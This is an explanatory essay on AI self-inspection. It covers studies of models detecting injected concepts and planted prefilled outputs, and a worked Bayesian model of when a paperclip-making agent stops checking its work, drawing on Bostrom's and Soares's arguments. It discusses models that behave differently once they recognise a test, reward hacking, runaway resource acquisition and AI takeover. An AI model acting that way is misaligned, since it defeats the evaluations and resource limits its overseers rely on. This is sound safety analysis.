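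Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing whether a system can recognise a fault in its own processing. But the question already described the kind of fault to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Stronger injections also damaged the answers. After he injected "vegetables", the model said in one answer that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The same network has to detect the fault and report it, so a large enough fault disrupts the report too.

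Lindsey cautions that the models usually fail these tests, which use only a few prompts in an artificial setting. The models may have made up many details in their explanations. Injections affect the check for planted words most strongly just past the middle of the network, and the detection of injected thoughts about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities seem to depend on different mechanisms. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is that the models have a collection of narrow mechanisms and no general ability to inspect themselves.

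Later work supports the basic finding about injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found moderate detection rates without false alarms, and traced the ability to the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Suppressing the internal patterns associated with refusals improved detection by about 50 percent. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was wrong but often named a common object instead of the injected concept. Detection of this kind could lead a model to check its work, but would not identify what to correct.

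### Newer models and longer histories

In *Prefill awareness* (March 2026), Africa, Souly and colleagues tested whether models notice text planted in their outputs, without altering the models' internal activity. They reported that this ability varied between models and datasets, was shallow, and rarely appeared in normal conversation unless someone asked about it.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with questions on which a model consistently prefers one of two answers. A planted answer that contradicts the preference is evidence of tampering, much as an out-of-character action is in Orseau and Ring's test. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of these planted answers, with no false positives.

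With rates like these, an alarm is strong evidence of tampering, but the absence of one does little to rule it out. Suppose half of the answers in a model's record are planted and contradict its preferences. If the model detects 35 percent of them, then 39 percent of the answers it does not flag are still planted (0.65/1.65). If it detects 9 percent, the figure is 48 percent, barely below the original half. The test also doesn't cover forgeries that agree with the model's preferences, which should be harder to spot.

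Open models also appear to be unreliable. Ten of them claimed to have intended about 27 percent of the responses that researchers had planted, according to *LLMs fail to reliably self-report adversarial prefill attacks, study finds*, PulseAugur's brief summary of another experiment.

Better detection would create a problem for safety research. Wang and colleagues point out that many tests of alignment and of resistance to misuse depend on prefilled outputs. If a model recognises that an output was prefilled and behaves differently as a result, the tests may no longer show how it would behave after producing the same words itself.

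## A worked case of an agent checking a finished task

An agent that can doubt its own memory or program has to decide how long to keep checking them. If checking can never remove all doubt, it might seem that the agent should never stop. The best-known version of this worry involves a machine that makes paperclips.

### One million paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. If an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it has a use for all the matter it can get. Limiting the number seems like the obvious solution, since an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips should build a factory, make them and stop.

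Bostrom thinks the AI may not stop after making a million paperclips. Its evidence that they exist is imperfect, so if it is a sensible Bayesian agent, it never assigns zero probability to having failed. It could recount the paperclips, inspect each one again for faults, and build enormous computers to search for some obscure mistake. Each step makes success slightly more probable than halting would. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for a modest goal.

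As Bostrom acknowledges, the argument works only if the agent's doubt never disappears and acting on that doubt sacrifices nothing the agent cares about. The first condition is much safer to assume than the second. In an earlier version, about an agent that makes 32 paperclips, he wrote that the agent would keep testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. He also allows that a penalty for large side effects might prevent the problem.

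Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes a similar point with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Extra buckets earn no extra points once the cauldron is full, but the broom maximises its *expected* score. If it is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

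### Doubt about the world is enough

Bostrom mentions that the AI might have hallucinated making the paperclips, or might have false memories of it. A Cartesian agent can't consider false memories, but it can doubt other things. Its camera might show the same paperclip twice, or a counting machine might skip every thousandth one. These are facts about the environment, so the agent can consider them. Such a hypothesis keeps a positive probability after any number of successful counts, provided those counts had a nonzero probability under it. The argument therefore applies even to an agent with a perfect memory and a faultless processor.

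The agent has to care about the paperclips themselves and not only about its percepts. Suppose the only reward AIXI could ever earn were one point for the millionth paperclip. Once the point arrives, it is in AIXI's history, and AIXI is certain of having received it. Nothing AIXI could discover about the paperclips would change that, so it has no reason to count them again. An agent that doubted its memory could still wonder whether it had really received the point, so self-doubt makes a difference for a goal of this kind.

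### When another check stops being worthwhile

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let the value of achieving the goal be 1. The agent believes it has finished but assigns probability $d_0=1/1{,}000$ to having failed. If the task is unfinished, each check misses the problem with probability $m=1/10$, independently of the other checks. A check never raises a false alarm, and the agent can fix any problem it finds without reducing its payoff. Each check reduces the payoff by $c=1/1{,}000{,}000$, or one millionth of the goal's value.

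By Bayes' rule, the agent's doubt after $n$ clean checks is

$$d_n=\frac{d_0m^n}{d_0m^n+1-d_0}\approx d_0m^n.$$

Another check is worth $(1-m)\,d_n$, which is the probability that the task is unfinished times the probability that the check would reveal it. In millionths, rounded:

| Clean checks so far | Remaining doubt | Gain from one more check | Cost of one more check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 1 |
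| 1 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent makes three checks and declines the fourth. Planning several more checks together wouldn't help, because each would gain less than the one before and carry the same penalty. Soares's broom, at 99.9 percent confidence, starts in the top row. If fetching and checking carried a penalty, it would stop while still assigning a probability of about one in a million to having failed.

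In general, the agent keeps checking as long as $(1-m)\,d_0m^n>c$. Dividing both sides by $(1-m)\,d_0$ and taking logarithms turns this into

$$n<\frac{\ln\big((1-m)\,d_0/c\big)}{\ln(1/m)}.$$

The number of checks is the right-hand side rounded up. Here $(1-m)\,d_0/c$ is 900, and the base-10 logarithm of 900 is about 2.95, so the agent makes three checks.

The number of checks therefore grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of prior doubt to cost. If the cost of a check falls by a factor of a thousand, or the goal becomes a thousand times more valuable, the agent makes three more checks. At a cost of $10^{-12}$ it makes nine, and at $10^{-30}$ it makes 27. The number grows faster when checks are weaker. If each one finds only 1 percent of failures, the agent makes 230 before stopping.

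### A checker that always reports success

Now suppose the agent also assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a fault in its checker, the part of its program that compares the count with the target. A checker with this fault reports success every time. The agent also thinks that, given this fault, there is a 50% chance the task is unfinished, perhaps because the same code controlled when the factory stopped.

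The probability that the checker is broken *and* the task is unfinished is then 1/100,000 × 1/2, or five millionths. A broken checker reports success whether or not the task is finished, so another clean result from it can't reduce this figure. But an outside inspector at the same price, who also misses one failure in ten, could find the problem. After three clean checks of its own, the agent faces these choices, again in millionths:

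| Clean checks so far | Doubt if the checker works | Doubt if it is broken | Gain from another check of its own | Gain from an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of its own | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Three of its own and one outside | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

If each outside check uses up one millionth of the goal's value, only the first is worth making. A Cartesian agent would leave out the five millionths and value that check at 0.9 millionths, so it would decline. By the self-doubting agent's figures, declining loses 4.4 millionths of the goal's value. In this case, self-doubt leads the agent to make one extra check, not to turn the solar system into computers.

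If the inspector were available from the start, the agent would do better to skip its own checker. Three outside checks would reduce the total doubt from 1,005 millionths to about one millionth, and the agent would then stop checking.

The inspector helps only if the agent can read the report correctly. Suppose the part of the agent that reads every result is faulty and turns each "failure" into "success". Neither kind of check can now reduce the five millionths. The agent makes three checks and stops with a doubt of six millionths, ten times what it had after the successful outside check. This doubt will remain for as long as the agent exists, but the agent has no reason to keep checking, because no result could change what it does next.

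The agent may still have reason to act on the doubt in other ways. It could pay an inspector to repair any problem without reporting back. If its goal were *at least* one million paperclips, it could also make a second million without checking the first, since the second batch would help even if the agent misread every result. If the goal were *exactly* one million, the second batch would almost certainly turn a success into a failure.

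### Which assumptions remove the stopping point

The agent stops in this model because its checks have a price, the price stays the same, and the agent can keep count. Changing these assumptions has different effects:

| Change to the model | Does the agent still stop? |
|---|---|
| Checks are free | No |
| Each check costs a tenth of the one before | No |
| The agent has no other use for its resources | No, unless checking endangers the goal |
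| The agent does not discount the future | Yes, if checks still use resources it values |
| Something resets the tally after every check | No, unless the agent sometimes stops at random |

If checks have no downside, any gain justifies another one. After 100 clean checks the doubt is about $10^{-103}$, and the next check still has positive value. A real computer might stop anyway, because standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds $1-10^{-17}$ to 1. After 14 clean checks, a program that compared total expected values would compute a tie. A program that compared only the gains would keep checking, so rounding would be a poor safeguard.

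Bostrom expects the price of resources to fall as technology improves, so an AI might go on acquiring them despite steeply diminishing returns. In the model, the agent never stops checking if the cost of a check falls at least as fast as its doubt. If each check costs a tenth of the one before, every check gains about 900 times its cost, and the endless series costs less than 1.2 millionths in total by the agent's own accounting. If the cost levels off anywhere above zero, the agent eventually stops.

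In Bostrom's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips may have no other use for its resources, so it loses nothing by checking its work again, however much the checks harm everyone else. But a check could also damage the result. Counting a million paperclips might bend one beyond repair, and taking over a planet might provoke people to fight back. If each check has a 1 in 10 billion chance of ruining a finished job, the agent stops after seven checks.

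The agent in the model above stops checking even though the model has no discounting. A discount can replace the price of a check if the agent gets the goal's value only when it declares the job finished. At a discount of one millionth per step, a free check that takes one step reduces that value by one millionth, and the agent stops after three checks. But if the value arrives as soon as the millionth paperclip exists, further checking doesn't delay it. The discount then makes later repairs less valuable but never worthless, so an agent with free checks keeps checking.

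The model also assumes that a finished job stays finished, but Soares's leak could open at any time. If the chance of a new leak is one in a million per hour, the broom's doubt rises back above the stopping point within an hour of its third clean check. The broom then has good reason to keep checking, and the number of checks depends on how long the cauldron must stay full.

A forged tally causes a different problem. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment could reset the tally to zero after every check. The agent would then always believe it was about to make its first check, with a gain of 900 millionths of the goal's value and a loss of one millionth. It would check forever, even though it has no self-doubt, and after a million checks it would have lost as much as the goal's full value.

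Suppose instead that the agent knows its tally may be false. Whatever number it reads, it gives a probability $q$ to the tally being a forgery and to no check having taken place. If the tally shows $n$ clean checks, its doubt is roughly

$$(1-q)\,d_0m^n+q\,d_0.$$

The second term does not shrink as the tally grows. If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, this term adds one millionth to the doubt, and the agent makes a fourth check before stopping. If $q$ is 1 in 100, it adds ten millionths, so another check always seems to gain at least nine millionths. When $q$ is above $1/900$, self-doubt keeps an agent checking forever if it decides afresh each time from the tally alone, even though every check carries a penalty.

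The agent could avoid this by choosing a rule in advance that includes some randomness, as in Orseau and Ring's theorem about agents that do better by acting at random. Take the extreme case in which the agent forgets every check. A fixed rule makes it check either never or forever. If it stops with probability $s$ at each decision instead, its expected loss is about

$$d_0\,\frac{s}{1-(1-s)\,m}+c\,\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

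The first term is the probability that a failure gets past every check, and the second is the loss from checking. The agent does best if it stops about 3 percent of the time. It then makes about 32 checks on average and loses about 66 millionths of the goal, compared with 1,000 millionths if it never checked. With a reliable tally it would lose only about four millionths, so the tally would be worth about 62 millionths to the agent.

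### Capped goals and limited effort

Bostrom considers giving the AI a wider target, such as anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, but argues that it would go on counting because it still couldn't be certain of having hit the target. Whether he is right depends on the penalty for each check. Suppose the wider target reduces the initial doubt from one in a thousand to one in a million. With a penalty of one millionth, even the first check is no longer worth making. If there is no penalty, the wider target makes no difference.

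Another proposal is to have the AI accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. The agent in the model meets this threshold before its first check. Bostrom objects that the rule doesn't determine which plan the AI will accept. The first one it thinks of might be the plan that maximises the probability of success, with all the infrastructure that involves. John Danaher, who summarised the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, admits he doesn't know what to make of this. He finds it hard to say how far-fetched a possibility can be and still count when the subject is an advanced AI. Bostrom's objection shows that the threshold doesn't rule out the extreme plan, but it gives no reason to think the AI is likely to choose it. Designers could require the plan that reaches 95 percent with the fewest resources, though they would then have to decide what counts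 as a resource.

In her notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace suggests short time horizons, goals that take few resources to fulfil and preferences that avoid risk. A strict deadline is the most effective of these in the model. If the paperclips must exist by midnight, a repair at one minute past achieves nothing, so even a check that uses no resources has no value then. But if the agent gives any probability to its clock being fast, such a check after midnight has some value again.

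Readers of Grace's notes proposed caps on the AI's energy, its computing cycles and the area in which it may act. A cap on energy would stop the checking regardless of what the agent believes, because each check uses energy. The reader who suggested it saw that the cap would have to cover everything under the AI's control, but nobody in the discussion explained how to define that. Soares raises the related difficulty that a system with a limited overall goal may contain parts that pursue unlimited goals, such as a process that keeps trying to improve the system's memory usage.

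One reader thought the problem unrealistic, because nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never finished optimising. The bill would restrain the machine if its owner could switch it off, or if the machine counted the bill as a cost, but an agent that cared only about paperclips would not. Another reader proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. He argued that a machine able to understand the part about paperclips could understand the rest. Perhaps it could, but an agent that maximised its chance of obeying the whole instruction would then also have to check whether the world was going on as usual.

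Soares wants a system that does not "try too hard", even when it has plenty of resources. A penalty for each check has this effect in the model, as long as the penalty accounts for everything people care about. If it accounts only for electricity, the agent still stops after three checks, but each check could drain a lake. Soares points out that Mickey's scoring rule has the same flaw, since it leaves out most of what Mickey cares about.

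Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about limited effort in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research so far and do not prove it. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that companies have little reason to sell lazy AI, and that nobody knows how to aim an AI at any target in a way that would last if it became superintelligent.

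They also remark that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is unsatisfied overall. This shows a limit of any remedy based on competing goals. If the paperclip agent also wanted as many staples as possible, it would soon stop counting paperclips, because it would have another use for its resources, and put them all into making staples.

More recently, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposed giving AI systems things they want that are easy to provide, even if their designers never intended them to want those things. This might reduce reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. It might also make the system try less hard, which developers could test for and perhaps correct with a little training. By the paper's own account, the approach would not work indefinitely, because an AI vastly more powerful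 than humanity might still take control. In the model, checking becomes easier as the agent's power grows, so an agent that once stopped after three checks because a fourth took too many resources may later be able to make forty.
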